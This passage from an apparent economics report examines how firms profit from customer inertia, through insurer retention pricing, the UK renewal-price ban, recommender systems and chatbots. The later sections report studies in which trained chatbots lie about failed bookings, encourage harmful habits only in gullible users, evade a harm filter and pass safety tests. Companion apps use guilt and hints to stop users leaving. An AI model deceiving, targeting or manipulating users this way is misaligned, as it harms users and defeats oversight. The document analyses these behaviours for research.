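Among customers due a large increase, the rise they would have faced depended mainly on whether they already paid more than $1,883.97 for six months' cover. Two 32-year-old men in the same county each needed an increase of about 22% to reach their indicated price. The one paying $814 would have faced a 4.8% increase, while the one paying $2,617 would have faced 20%. Men, people aged 41 to 62 and residents of areas where at least three-quarters of the population was "nonwhite" were overrepresented among those due the largest increases.

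The Markup called the result a "suckers list" of big spenders, but the label doesn't fit the second man well, because even after his 20% increase he would have paid slightly less than the new risk model indicated. By the cost test described earlier, the people treated worst were those already paying too much. One customer was paying $6,149.75 when the model indicated $1,795.52, and Allstate planned to lower that premium by $5.83.

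Allstate said it wanted to avoid extreme changes that might drive customers away. It called the analysis "inaccurate and misleading" because it had never used the plan. In a letter to Georgia regulators, it also argued that its price changes did no harm because they were revenue neutral. That argument doesn't fit the Maryland figures, where the planned cuts totaled about $120,000 over six months and the 1,831 largest increases alone totaled at least $327,000.

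Maryland's regulator rejected the plan because it would have produced "unfairly discriminatory" prices. At least 18 states had issued statements against such pricing in the five years before the analysis, but Allstate still used retention models in at least ten.

The filing is weak evidence that Allstate exploited inertia. It doesn't give each customer's predicted chance of staying, so outsiders can't check whether the people Allstate expected to stay would have fared worse. A customer with a high premium might be inattentive or have trouble finding another insurer willing to cover her. Allstate also limited the cuts to half a percent for everyone, which it could have done without predicting anyone's behaviour. The filing does show that Allstate planned to let predictions about customers' reactions affect how far their prices would stay from what its own risk estimates implied.

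### The renewal-price rule

Since 1 January 2022, British home and motor insurers have not been allowed to offer a customer a renewal price above the "equivalent new business price". This is what the insurer would charge her for the same policy if she were a new customer using the same sales channel. Vouchers and similar gifts to new customers count as price cuts. If Ann's insurer would charge her £350 as a new customer, it can't charge her £420 to renew.

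The FCA also required insurers to let customers cancel automatic renewal through the same channels they could use to buy a policy. A senior manager at each firm had to confirm every year that the firm was complying with the pricing rule. As Coen and colleagues point out, the regulator did not define which customers count as equivalent, so firms had to work this out within their own pricing models.

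Under the rule, an insurer can still predict who will stay and charge a higher margin to a type of customer who seldom switches, provided that new customers of that type pay the same. But the price now has to attract new customers as well as keep existing ones. If new customers of Ann's type compare prices carefully, their choices limit what she pays, even if she never opens her renewal letter.

### What happened to prices

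For the evaluation, Chan, Maxwell and colleagues (2025), economists at the FCA, collected about a tenth of the policies sold by 16 home insurers and 13 motor insurers from 2019 to early 2024. The average prices were as follows.

| | 2019 to 2021 | 2022 to early 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home, new customers | £176.64 | £222.36 | +£45.72 |
| Home, existing customers | £272.02 | £271.53 | −£0.49 |
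| Motor, new customers | £458.24 | £569.38 | +£111.14 |
| Motor, existing customers | £437.48 | £460.19 | +£22.71 |

In home insurance, existing customers paid more than new ones, and the gap fell from £95.38 to £49.17. Almost all of the fall came from higher prices for new customers, although existing customers also benefited because their prices stayed flat during high inflation. In motor insurance, new customers already paid more than existing ones, and the gap widened from £20.76 to £109.19. Chan and colleagues count this as a success because longstanding motor customers are usually lower risks and had been paying too much for their level of risk.

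Margins are a better test, since they allow for expected claims. In both markets, margins rose much less with tenure after the ban than before it. Some increases remained, but the FCA's supervisors generally found legitimate explanations for them. For instance, people who choose a more expensive policy for reasons other than price also tend to renew it. Most of the breaches supervisors found were technical errors.

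These comparisons don't show what prices would have been without the ban. Every insurer had to follow it, so no untouched group was available for comparison. Chan and colleagues instead compared groups of policies that insurers had price walked heavily with groups where they had done so little or not at all. Policies in the same group shared an insurer, an intermediary, a sales channel and a type of cover. For each group, the researchers estimated w, the average increase in margin for each extra year a customer had stayed. They then fitted the equation

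price = group effect + month effect + β × w × after

where "after" is 1 once the ban is in force and 0 before. The group effect captures lasting differences between groups, and the month effect captures changes that affect all groups alike, such as inflation. If β is negative, prices fell in the heavily walked groups relative to the others.

For motor insurance, β was about −247, and the average value of w fell by about 0.027 after the ban. Multiplying the two gives an estimated saving of £6.63 per policy. With 27.9 million policies a year, that comes to £185 million a year, or £1.6 billion over ten years after discounting future savings. The uncertainty range for the ten-year figure is £163 million to £3.0 billion. The FCA had originally forecast savings of £2.5 billion in motor insurance and £4.2 billion in both markets together. In home insurance, there was no statistically significant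 effect.

The motor result is less certain than the range suggests. The FCA's technical annex reports four other versions of the calculation for all motor customers. These versions treat extreme prices differently, add information about customers or measure price walking more simply. All four show a fall in prices, but none of the falls is statistically significant.

The groups also differed in how customers bought policies. Price comparison websites accounted for 42% of sales in the groups with more price walking, compared with 5% in the others, and prices on those websites might have moved differently even without the ban. Among new motor customers alone, the researchers found that prices fell in the groups with more price walking relative to the others. This is surprising, because insurers that had relied most on cheap first-year prices should have had to raise them the most.

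### Do bans soften competition?

The usual economic objection to such bans is that they make insurers compete less for new customers. Thomas (2012), in *Non-Risk Price Discrimination in Insurance*, argued before the ban that charging more at renewal lowers both average prices and insurers' profits. A ban would therefore raise the average price, although people who never switch would pay less and wasteful switching would fall.

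Coen and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about first-year prices in a model with inattentive customers. Two insurers sell to people who each buy cover for two years. Everyone compares prices in the first year, but a share λ then become passive and renew without looking. Nobody expects this to happen to them. When the insurers are equally attractive and there is no ban, the first-year price is

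first price = cost + c − K × δλ/(2 − λ)

where c is the margin insurers would charge if nobody became passive, K is the highest margin they can charge at renewal, and δ is the weight they put on next year's profit. The last term is the discount that insurers offer to win customers who may become passive.

Suppose that cover costs £300, c is £50, K is £100, δ is 0.9 and half the customers become passive. New customers then pay £320, and passive ones pay £400 at renewal. Active customers return to the market and pay £320 again. If a ban forces each insurer to charge all its customers the same price, the model gives a price of about £356 when the two insurers have equal market shares.

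| | Without a ban | With a ban |
|---|---|---|
| Passive customer, total for two years | £720 | £713 |
| Active customer, total for two years | £640 | £713 |
| Average price per year | £340 | £356 |

Passive customers gain £7 and active customers lose £73, while the insurers earn more. The first-year price always rises, but the average price can fall if insurers put little weight on future profit and can charge passive customers much more.

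The FCA doubted that charging more at renewal always strengthens competition. It reasoned that customers who wrongly believe they have a good deal don't look at rival insurers' offers, so rivals have little reason to make any.

Weak competition could also make a ban more harmful. Libatique, in *Banning loyalty penalties in insurance could backfire, expert warns*, reports on research by Xingyu Fu of UNSW Business School in Australia and colleagues. They argue that equal-price rules may work well in competitive markets but can help firms keep prices high where competition is weak. They recommend combining such rules with price caps.

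British prices clearly support one of these objections, that a ban takes bargains away from switchers. Home insurance prices rose £46 more for new customers than for existing ones, and the gap was £88 in motor insurance. MoneySavingExpert (2021), a consumer advice website, had predicted that people who regularly shopped around would pay more. Even so, over 85% of the first 5,000 votes in its founder's Twitter poll supported the ban, as did most of those from regular switchers.

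It is less clear whether competition weakened overall. Average prices fell by between 6% and 12%, depending on the type of insurance, from the last quarter before the ban to the first quarter after it. They later rose, but Chan and colleagues found that inflation-adjusted prices in 2022 and 2023 were similar to those before the ban. Many large insurers reported profits that were flat or lower than forecast in the first year and partly blamed the ban, according to PwC's *The loyalty penalty ban* (2023). If competition had collapsed, one would expect profits to have risen, although rising repair costs also reduced them.

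The £6.63 estimate doesn't show whether the ban lowered prices overall. If the ban had made every insurer compete less and raised all prices by £10, the equation would have treated the increase as part of the month effect. It would still have shown a saving if prices in the heavily walked groups had risen by less than prices in the other groups. The FCA's annex acknowledges that insurers may also have raised prices on lightly walked policies to make up for lost revenue elsewhere, which would make the estimated saving too large.

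The different results for the two markets partly fit Fu's argument. The ten largest firms had about 80% of the home insurance market in 2022, compared with 65% of the motor market. Chan and colleagues suggest that weaker competition could explain why they found no effect on home prices. But neither market was highly concentrated by the usual measures, and the effect in home insurance may have been too small to detect.

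The share of customers who left their insurers also changed little overall. Between 2020 and 2022, it fell from 26% to 25% for home insurance and rose from 39% to 40% for motor insurance. Newer customers left slightly more often than before and longstanding ones less often. A ban should give longstanding customers less reason to leave, but these figures don't show the large reduction in wasteful switching that Thomas's argument would predict.

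### New products for new customers

An insurer can avoid much of the rule's effect by selling more than one product. Suppose it has many inert customers paying £420 for Brand A. If it cuts Brand A's price to £350 to attract newcomers, it has to offer existing customers the same price. If it instead launches a similar Brand B at £350, it can attract newcomers with that product and keep charging Brand A's existing customers £420, as long as it would also charge newcomers to Brand A £420.

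Chan and colleagues describe a version of this called brand cycling. An insurer prices a brand cheaply until it has enough customers, raises the price for everyone, and then attracts new customers through another brand. Insurers can also rename an existing policy "Silver" or "Gold" and sell newcomers a cheaper "Bronze" version. The number of basic "essentials" car policies on one comparison website almost tripled after the ban. Household budgets were under pressure at the time, so some of these products may simply have met demand for cheaper cover. The FCA judges case by case whether a firm is trying to avoid the rule.

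Coen and colleagues provide stronger evidence that the ban itself led to new products. They studied eight million quote requests made from 2019 to 2023 on Compare the Market, Britain's largest comparison website for car insurance. After the ban, the third of insurers whose products had the most existing customers offered 50% more products than before, while other insurers' ranges hardly changed.

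After the ban, products with many existing customers also became less competitive for newcomers, as one would expect if insurers were keeping prices high to profit from those existing customers. Products that sold well to a particular group of customers had tended to sell well to the same group the next year, but after the ban they tended to sell less well.

After the ban, customers who didn't switch still paid 40% more than the cheapest price available to them. This figure overstates how much insurers gained from customers' inertia, because the cheapest of dozens of quotes may come with worse cover or service. Even among people who bought through the website, fewer than half chose the cheapest policy. But the rule only limits Ann's renewal price to what a newcomer would pay for the same product. If her insurer now attracts newcomers with a different product, she can still pay much more than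 they do.

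## Recommendations, reminders and chatbots

If Ann's insurer keeps her on Brand A at £420 while selling Brand B at £350, it earns an extra £70 a year from her until she finds out about Brand B. Whether she finds out may depend on agents that don't set prices, such as those that choose which emails to send her, order the policies on the website or answer her questions.

### Profiting while the price stays the same

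A firm's agent can leave a cheaper plan unmentioned, skip a reminder, list more expensive products first or talk a user out of leaving. Whether staying silent is profitable depends on the same retention probabilities that pricing software uses.

Suppose a phone company earns £12 a month from a user on her current plan and would earn £8 from her on a cheaper plan that suits her better. If the agent says nothing, she stays with probability r₀. If it recommends the cheaper plan, she stays with probability r₁ and moves to that plan. The recommendation is profitable only if

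r₁ × 8 > r₀ × 12

For a user with a 50% chance of staying, the recommendation is profitable if it raises that chance above 75%. For a user with a 90% chance of staying, it can never be profitable, because that chance would have to rise above 135%. A profit-maximising agent will therefore mention the cheaper plan only to people who are likely to leave. It will tell Ben but not Ann, although every plan costs the same for both.

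The firm has even less to gain from sending a reminder. If a subscriber pays £10 a month for a service she has stopped using, reminding her of it can only lose the firm money, unless she starts using it again.

The order of a list can matter too. Suppose six in ten of the phone company's users take whichever plan is at the top, while the rest look for the cheapest. Putting the £12 plan first earns an average of £10.40 per user, and putting the £8 plan first earns £8. An agent that tries both orders and keeps the more profitable one will put the £12 plan first, even with no information about which users compare plans.

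An agent that aims to keep users, rather than earn the most from them, would recommend the cheaper plan whenever doing so made people more likely to stay. That objective looks safer, but good advice can also make people leave.

### Advice that drove customers away

The best evidence comes from the telephone experiment mentioned earlier. Ascarza, Iyengar and Schleicher (2016), in *The Perils of Proactive Churn Prevention Using Plan Recommendations*, worked with a South American mobile phone company whose customers bought a fixed amount of credit each month and got a bonus on top. Anyone who ran out could buy more credit, but without the bonus. Plans renewed automatically, and customers could change plan or leave.

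The customers in the experiment were on plans that cost about $38 a month on average, but they spent about $113. Given their past usage, a plan with a higher fixed fee would have cut their total bill. The company phoned 54,089 of them, chosen at random, and recommended a plan with a monthly fee of $47 or $63. Anyone who accepted within a month also got $15 of extra credit a month for the next three months. The company left another 10,058 customers alone.

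Over the next three months, 10.0% of the customers in the group it phoned left, compared with 6.4% of the others. Only 828 people, or 1.5%, accepted the offer. Those who stayed with the company spent about as much as they would have without the call, so almost all of the lost revenue came from departures. The loss averaged $3.60 a month for each customer in the group.

The results give some support to both earlier explanations, that the call reduced inertia and that it drew attention to past usage. Among customers who declined the offer, 8.2% changed plan anyway during the three months, compared with 6.5% of those the company had not contacted. People who decline an offer may differ from the rest, but the gap remained after the researchers adjusted for past usage and current plan.

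The call raised departures by 4.8 percentage points among people whose past spending varied a lot from month to month, and by 2.7 points among the others.

A simpler possibility is that people dislike sales calls. To check this, Ascarza and colleagues looked at another campaign, in which the same company texted customers an offer of a discount on a new handset if they committed to 18 months. Among those who did not accept, 0.54% left, compared with 0.41% of customers who got no text, a difference that could be due to chance. But a text is less intrusive than a call, and these customers had a different type of plan. The researchers also could not see whether the people who left had joined a rival.

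### What a retention-maximising system would learn

The company's managers designed the calls and hoped they would help customers. A learning system would receive only the results. The researchers report the results for four groups of about 2,565 customers each, with unusually high or low values on two measures: how much spending varied, and how far it exceeded the plan's credit.

| Spending before the campaign | Left without a call | Left after a call | Effect of calling on revenue over three months |
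|---|---|---|---|
| Variable, slightly above the plan | 7.3% | 15.0% | −$5.89 |
| Variable, far above the plan | 6.8% | 14.3% | −$41.86 |
| Steady, slightly above the plan | 8.8% | 8.1% | +$6.75 |
| Steady, far above the plan | 7.5% | 9.3% | −$11.10 |

An agent that maximised retention and treated these figures as accurate would phone only the third group. The others would become "do not disturb" customers and keep paying more than they needed to. The agent could do this using only records of who got a call and who left, without any data showing that the recommended plan was cheaper.

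The figures for the two steady groups are too uncertain to support firm conclusions, so a careful system would keep experimenting on them. In the two variable groups, calling customers roughly doubled the rate at which they left, and this is unlikely to be due to chance. The clearest revenue loss came from customers with variable spending far above their plan. A system designed to maximise either retention or revenue would not call them.

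A badly designed system might wrongly count the campaign as a success, because only 5.9% of the people who accepted the offer left, a slightly lower share than among customers who got no call. That comparison leaves out the 98.5% who did not accept, whose departures caused the loss.

### Recommending what users overrate

When a firm's agent does make a recommendation, the user may consider nothing else. Heidhues, Köster and Kőszegi (2023), in *Steering Fallible Consumers*, study an intermediary that shows a consumer one product out of many, at a fixed price, and earns a commission if she buys it. She judges the product by

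perceived value = true value + mistake

where both values are net of the price. In the simplest case, she buys if the perceived value is positive. The intermediary picks the product she is most likely to buy, and the effect on her depends on what it knows. It may know which products would really benefit her. Or it may know which ones she will overrate, such as a credit card with complicated fees if her messages show that she knows little about finance.

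Suppose a phone company sells many optional extras. Four in ten are worth £10 more to a user than they cost, and the others are worth £10 less. Whatever an extra's true worth, she is equally likely to judge it correctly, overrate it by £15 or underrate it by £15.

| How the agent picks an extra | Chance that she buys | Her average gain per recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 47% | £0.67 |
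| By what it is worth to her | 67% | £6.67 |
| By how much she overrates it | 100% | −£2.00 |

Of these three methods, the last sells the most and is the only one that leaves her worse off than no recommendation would. If she knew how the agent had picked the extra, she could subtract £15 from her own estimate, buy only the good extras and gain £4 on average. Heidhues, Köster and Kőszegi assume that consumers don't make this correction. In their model, consumers who otherwise judge products sensibly still lose when an intermediary has very good information about their mistakes.

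The researchers argue that much steering in practice works by changing how people see a product. For example, a firm may test two ways of presenting the same product and keep the one that sells more. The researchers think recommendations are more likely to help if they follow interests a person has declared or a search she has started.

Exploiting mistakes isn't always harmful in the model. Someone who wrongly rejects good products may gain from a push to buy. An inert user is a little like this, because she passes over better deals and would often gain from a push to switch. But her current supplier has little reason to encourage her to leave.

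### Faults that stay hidden

The harm from a misjudged product also depends on how soon the user discovers her mistake. Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues (2025), in *When Big Data Enables Behavioral Manipulation*, call a product glossy if for a while it looks better than it is. For example, a mobile game may let beginners win easily, or a service may have costs that appear only later.

Suppose half of a platform's products are good and half are bad. Half of the bad ones are glossy, and their faults stay hidden, while the faults of the other bad ones show within a month. The platform has learned from similar users' experience which products are glossy. The user doesn't know which they are, or that the platform knows.

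A product without gloss has a two-thirds chance of being good and a one-third chance of disappointing the user within the month. A glossy product is certainly bad, but it won't disappoint her while the gloss lasts. The platform therefore does better to recommend a product without gloss if gloss wears off in a few days, but the glossy product is the safer choice if gloss lasts for years.

The user's own reasoning makes this worse. After a month without trouble, she raises her estimate of the probability that the product is good from one-half to two-thirds. This is correct given what she knows, but the platform knows the product is bad. In the full model the platform also sets prices, so it can charge her more because she is more confident, and the harm comes from prices as well as recommendations.

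Acemoglu and colleagues find that the platform's extra knowledge benefits users when gloss fades quickly and harms them when it lasts. In the latter case, a wider choice of products increases the harm, because the platform has more glossy ones to pick from. The result assumes that users learn nothing from the recommendations themselves. If they understood the platform's position, they might treat any unexpected recommendation as a trick, and the platform's knowledge would then be useless.

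Inattention could make gloss last longer. A user who never reads her bills won't learn from a hidden fee, even if it appears on every one. Insurance seems especially vulnerable, because a customer who makes no claims may pay for years without learning how her insurer handles them.

### Why engagement is a poor guide to what users want

A platform can fail its users even if its only goal is to make them better off. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare such a platform to a party host who sees that a guest has finished a bowl of crisps. The host might refill the bowl, although the guest was hoping someone would take it away. If the bowl had contained salad, refilling it would probably have been right. The host can't tell from how much the guest ate whether the guest wants a refill.

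In their model, a person watching a series of videos has an impulsive side and a considered side. Each video appeals to her impulsive side with probability p, in which case she watches the next one automatically. Otherwise, her considered side decides whether to continue. At some point she gets nothing more from watching, but she can stop only after a video that doesn't appeal to her impulsive side. On average, she watches p/(1 − p) more videos than she wants.

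Suppose each video takes time she could have spent on something worth 10p to her, and each video she wants is worth 15p. The first row shows where the platform starts, before it tries three changes.

| | Videos she wants | Extra videos | Session length | Net benefit to her |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original videos (p = 50%) | 10 | 1 | 11 | 40p |
| More compulsive videos (p = 80%) | 10 | 4 | 14 | 10p |
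| Videos that stay interesting longer (p = 50%) | 13 | 1 | 14 | 55p |
| Very compulsive videos (p = 90%) | 10 | 9 | 19 | −40p |

The changes in the second and third rows both lengthen the session from 11 videos to 14. A platform that measures only session length would rate them equally, although one leaves her 30p worse off and the other 15p better off. In the last row, her considered side foresees the loss, so she doesn't open the app. Kleinberg and colleagues use this to explain why some heavy users suddenly quit.

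Watching the next video resembles an automatic renewal, because the session continues unless the user does something. Session length corresponds to the number of months people keep a subscription, which inattention can greatly increase, as the card-replacement study suggested. The model assumes that users know their own weakness and avoid a platform that would harm them overall, whereas naive users would keep coming back.

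Kleinberg and colleagues argue that the meaning of engagement depends on the content, not that platforms should ignore engagement. They add that even a small amount of other data about users could help a platform distinguish content people value from content they consume on impulse.

### The reminder that kept people up

A large field experiment shows how a recommender system can defeat the purpose of a reminder. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, studied a short-video platform that wanted people to use it less late at night. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the platform ranked brief videos of celebrities encouraging viewers to go to bed higher than it otherwise would have, but only for a random group of users.

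During the campaign week, late-night use rose by 14.75% in the group with the boost, and total use rose by 2.18%. The increase lasted for several weeks after the boost ended.

Luo and colleagues think the platform had been showing some people fewer celebrity videos than they would have liked, and so had little data on how they would respond to more. The campaign supplied that data, and the system kept recommending related videos after the reminders stopped. People designed the reminder and the boost, but the system learned this lasting change from the data.

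The researchers describe this partly as an improvement, because the system became better at matching videos to tastes. That may be true for some viewers, but the evidence comes from what people watched, and people who regretted staying up would have produced much the same viewing data.

The sleep reminders were themselves entertainment, delivered by a system that learned from whatever held people's attention, so this result doesn't mean that reminders in general backfire. A plain message that a subscription is about to renew gives a recommender system little to learn from.

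### A chatbot that learned whom to mislead

Training can also teach a chatbot to treat a few users badly and everyone else well. Williams, Carroll and colleagues showed this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They used reinforcement learning on feedback from simulated users to further train Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that its makers had already trained to be safe.

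A second language model played the users and scored each reply from 1 to 10. After each round, the researchers treated the highest-scoring sixteenth of conversations as if users had given them a thumbs-up and the lowest-scoring sixteenth as if users had given them a thumbs-down. They then adjusted the chatbot to produce more replies like the first group and fewer like the second. Nobody told the chatbot to manipulate anyone, but the researchers designed situations in which harmful replies could earn high scores.

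In one of these, simulated users with problems such as gambling, smoking or violent anger consulted a therapy chatbot. Some were "gameable", meaning they gave high scores to replies that encouraged the habit. When only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in that group while still giving the other 98% appropriate advice.

The chatbot could tell the groups apart because it saw notes about each user. The notes on gameable users suggested that they were gullible or relied too heavily on the chatbot, while the notes on other users described them as independent. Two almost identical users could therefore get opposite advice if their notes described different characters.

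### How little the chatbot needed to know

A calculation shows why such clues matter. Suppose a harmful reply raises the score by one point if the user is gameable and lowers it by one point otherwise. It then raises the expected score only if the user is more likely than not to be gameable. If 2% of users are gameable, a harmful reply to a random user lowers the score 98% of the time. Because there are 49 other users for each gameable one, a clue makes a harmful reply raise the expected score if the clue is more than 49 times as common among gameable users as among the rest.

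A chatbot can also learn to identify gameable users from a clue unrelated to gullibility. In follow-up tests, Williams and colleagues removed the character descriptions and made favourite colour the only difference in the notes. Gameable users liked red and the others liked blue. The chatbot learned this rule faster than it had learned to use gullibility, perhaps because its safety training had made it more careful with people described as gullible.

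In another test, the two groups started with identical information, so the chatbot could learn about a user only from how the conversation went. It often picked the wrong people, but it gave harmful replies far more often in conversations with gameable users (75%) than in those with others (20%).

These follow-up tests were easier in one respect, because half of the users were gameable instead of 2%. When the two groups are equal in size, even a weak clue makes it more likely that a user belongs to one than the other. At 2%, targeting might have been unprofitable for a chatbot that had only the conversation to go on, or might have required a longer conversation.

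Firms' agents often have better clues about users than a favourite colour. The insurers the FCA studied knew which customers renewed automatically, and an agent that handles cancellations may see years of payments and complaints. The experiment doesn't show that such an agent would exploit inert users, because the simulated users gave ratings and had no subscription to renew. But the same mechanism would apply if not mentioning a cheaper plan raised the agent's reward with some users and lowered it with others.

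### Why the usual safeguards missed it

In a second setting, closer to ordinary customer service, a chatbot tried to book flights, hotels or tickets for users, but its booking tool always failed. Users couldn't see the failure and gave low scores when the chatbot admitted it, so the chatbot learned to tell them the booking had succeeded.

Williams and colleagues then used another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This stopped the lies about bookings, but the chatbot learned to talk people out of booking instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. The filter was worse at detecting this kind of harm. A firm that forbade its agent only from lying to departing customers might get a similar result.

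The researchers also added examples of safe behaviour to the training data, but this did little to reduce the harm in the therapy setting, even when such examples made up as much as 75% of the data. The chatbot did score better on standard safety tests, which made the improvement in its safety look larger than it was.

Those tests measured toxic language and sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter a user. When 2% of the users in training were gameable, the trained chatbot scored no worse than the original. The test questions contained none of the clues that triggered its harmful replies.

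When asked to explain its reasoning, the chatbot almost always justified harmful advice as being good for the user. In one case, though, it gave a more commercial reason in its private notes for encouraging a fictional restaurant owner to take methamphetamine. It wrote that it had to agree with him "to keep him coming back to therapy". Such notes may not reflect how a model reached its answer, so this is weak evidence of a motive.

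Williams and colleagues found similar harmful behaviour in larger models, with up to 27 billion parameters. They did not test the chatbots with real people, and some of their settings were unrealistic, such as a booking tool that never worked. They also rewarded the chatbots over only one or two replies, because training over longer conversations was unstable. The study therefore shows that this kind of training can produce harmful behaviour, but not how often it does so in commercial products.

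### When users say goodbye

Some commercial chatbots try to stop people from leaving a conversation. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested six popular apps that offer friendship, romance or emotional support. The study first looked at how conversations ended in three sets of chatbot users, including users of one of the six apps. Between 11.5% and 23.2% of the conversations contained an explicit goodbye, which gives an app a clear signal that the user is about to leave.

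In the main test, a language model played the user. In each of 200 conversations per app, it exchanged four pairs of messages with the chatbot and then said goodbye. Two of the researchers classified the replies, counting a reply as manipulative if, for instance, it made the user feel guilty, hinted at something she would miss or ignored the goodbye.

| App | Manipulative replies to a goodbye |
|---|---|
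| PolyBuzz | 59% |
| Talkie | 57% |
| Replika | 31% |
| Character.ai | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The average for the first five apps was 37.4%. Flourish is a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, and unlike the others it sold no premium extras at the time. The contrast fits the idea that commercial incentives matter, but one app isn't enough to establish it.

The test also doesn't show where the replies came from. De Freitas and colleagues mention that developers may have asked for them in the chatbot's instructions, or that they may have emerged when firms trained their models. On Character.ai, users create many of the characters, so a clingy reply may also come from how another user wrote the character. The replies appeared after only four exchanges with a new user, which gave the apps little information about who was vulnerable. They therefore look more like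 general behavior toward users than the targeting that Williams and colleagues found.

A firm can produce such behaviour without any training by telling a language model to keep users from leaving. It can also rely on employees instead. The complaint in the Amazon Prime case, which a later section covers, was about cancellation steps that employees had designed.

### Which goodbyes keep people talking

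To measure the effect of these replies, De Freitas and colleagues built a chatbot and had 1,161 adults talk to it for 15 minutes. Each participant then said goodbye and received one of six scripted replies, five of which copied tactics from the apps. They could then leave or keep talking for up to ten minutes. Another 1,137 adults read a goodbye exchange from an imaginary app and rated from 0 to 100 how likely they would be to stop using it.

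| Reply to the goodbye | Average messages sent afterwards | Intention to stop using the app |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 0.23 | 46 |
| Hint that there is one more thing to say | 3.60 | 43 |
| Pretending to grab the user's arm | 1.59 | 74 |
| Protest that the user hasn't answered | 1.46 | 60 |
| Complaint that the user is leaving already | 0.98 | 48 |
| Plea that the chatbot needs the user | 0.93 | 70 |

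All five tactics kept people talking for longer, but not because they enjoyed it. Those who were given the hint mostly stayed because they wanted to know what the chatbot would say. Some of the other replies made people angry enough to answer back. In a sample of participants who sent at least one more message after a manipulative reply, three-quarters repeated that they were leaving, many of them politely.

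The hint kept people for only 98 seconds on average, compared with 16 seconds after a neutral farewell. Keeping someone in a chat for another minute also differs from keeping her subscribed for another year. But in both cases the person is trying to leave, and a chatbot that handles cancellations could use the same tactics.

On these figures, a learning agent whose objective was the number of messages would choose the hint. If its objective also covered whether people came back, it would have reason to drop the pleas and the grabbing, which put people off, but it would still choose the hint. The hint held people longest, and although they rated it as more manipulative than a neutral farewell, they were no more likely to say they would stop using the app. Each participant saw it only once, so the experiments don't show how long it would keep working on someone who saw it every night.

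## What limits exploitation: rivals, law and users' own agents

A firm that treats its users badly may lose them to a rival, damage its reputation or break the law. The first two risks protect inert users least, because both depend on people noticing what the firm is doing and responding.

### Rivals and reputation

When firms compete for new customers, they give up much of their later profit in early discounts, but most of those discounts go to people who switch. Ben could get a new one every year, while Ann hasn't had one since she joined.

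Rivals can protect even fewer customers when a firm's software can tell who could easily switch, because the firm can then offer lower prices only to them. Li (2025), in *Regulating Online Algorithmic Pricing*, cites reports that the website of Staples, an office supplies chain, often showed lower prices to customers who seemed to be within about 20 miles of a competing shop. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, gives a similar hypothetical example in *Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Enforcement Policy Statement Regarding Personalized Pricing* (2026), in which a ride-hailing company charges some people more because they have no rival's app on their phones.

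Bad publicity can stop a practice for everyone, including people who never heard about it. Instacart, an American grocery delivery company, let retailers test different prices on individual shoppers in four cities. According to TechSpot's *The FTC is cracking down on companies* (2026), people who put the same products in their carts at the same time could see different prices, and Instacart ended the tests after customers objected. Shoppers can easily compare the price of the same groceries, but Ann and a neighbour would learn little by comparing their insurance premiums, because their houses and claims histories may differ.

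Bad publicity also costs a firm little of what it earns from inert users. Suppose an insurer makes an extra £70 a year from each of 10,000 inert customers, or £700,000 in total, and a newspaper investigation would cost it £5 million in lost sales. The practice is profitable if the chance of an investigation in any year is below 14%. Most of the lost sales would come from people who follow the news and compare insurers, while the inert customers would keep renewing.

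### American laws on personalised prices

Law can protect users who don't notice they are being exploited. But the new American pricing laws mostly cover shops, and firms profit more from inertia in contracts that renew automatically.

In January 2025 the FTC published preliminary findings from a study of personalised pricing. According to TechSpot, one finding was that companies could use personal data to charge more to people who seemed unfamiliar with a market, such as new parents and first-time car buyers. The law firm Alston & Bird noted in August 2026 that the FTC had still not released the full report.

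That month, a Senate subcommittee held a hearing on prices based on personal data. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Senate Judiciary Hearing Reveals Bipartisan Support for Federal Action* (2026) describes substantial agreement between the parties that Congress should act.

Two weeks later, the FTC proposed its policy statement for public comment. The agency says that Congress has not given it the power to ban personalised pricing, but it can act against unfair or deceptive practices. If customers reasonably expect everyone to see the same price, it wants firms to disclose that a price is personalised, on what basis and with which types of data. If adopted, the statement would not bind the FTC or anyone else.

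States have gone further. The Future of Privacy Forum (FPF), an American think tank, counted more than 100 state and federal bills on data-driven pricing in 2026. Three broad state laws were enacted that year, after New York passed a disclosure law in 2025. FPF's *Clean-Up on Aisle Three* (2026) compares the three 2026 laws.

| State | Who or what the law covers | Main rule | In effect from |
|---|---|---|---|
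| New York | Businesses that set prices with personal data | Disclosure | 2025 |
| Maryland | Large food shops and food delivery services | No higher food prices based on personal data | October 2026 |
| Connecticut | Retailers of goods and food delivery services | Ban on personalised prices, with exceptions | February 2027 |
| New Jersey | Groceries and household supplies | Ban on personalised prices, with exceptions | August 2027 |

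Connecticut also requires other businesses to tell customers when they have used personal data to raise an advertised price. New York's disclosure rule is broader and covers any price difference that results from personal data, according to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit's *Midyear Personalized Pricing Roundup*. A federal judge dismissed a challenge to New York's law. According to MultiState's *Surveillance Pricing Laws*, the judge held that a state may compel such disclosures if they are reasonably related to preventing deception and not unduly burdensome.

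Some stricter bills have stalled. New York's legislature voted for a ban in June 2026 (Campbell, 2026, *NY lawmakers vote to ban ‘surveillance pricing,’ but digital price tags survive*). But the state was missing from a list of places with bans that the privacy group EPIC published in mid-November in *New York City Becomes the Latest City to Ban Surveillance Pricing*. A California bill passed both houses but missed the deadline for a final vote, according to Gizmodo's *California's Surveillance Pricing Bill Misses Deadline to Advance to Gov. Newsom's Desk*.

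Cities have moved faster. Smalley (2026) reports in *NYC to bar surveillance pricing as momentum for bans grows nationwide* that New York's city council approved a ban by 44 votes to 5 in November, with fines of up to $1,000 for each violation. Seattle's ban became law the month before.

These laws would do little for someone in Ann's position. Groceries don't renew by themselves, so a shopper at least has to choose them each time. Maryland's law exempts prices in subscription contracts and temporary price changes meant to keep existing customers. Connecticut's ban covers only sellers of goods, so it leaves out insurers and gyms. The FTC's statement treats insurance as a product whose price has to vary with the customer's risk, but doesn't discuss the part of a premium that reflects their reluctance to leave.

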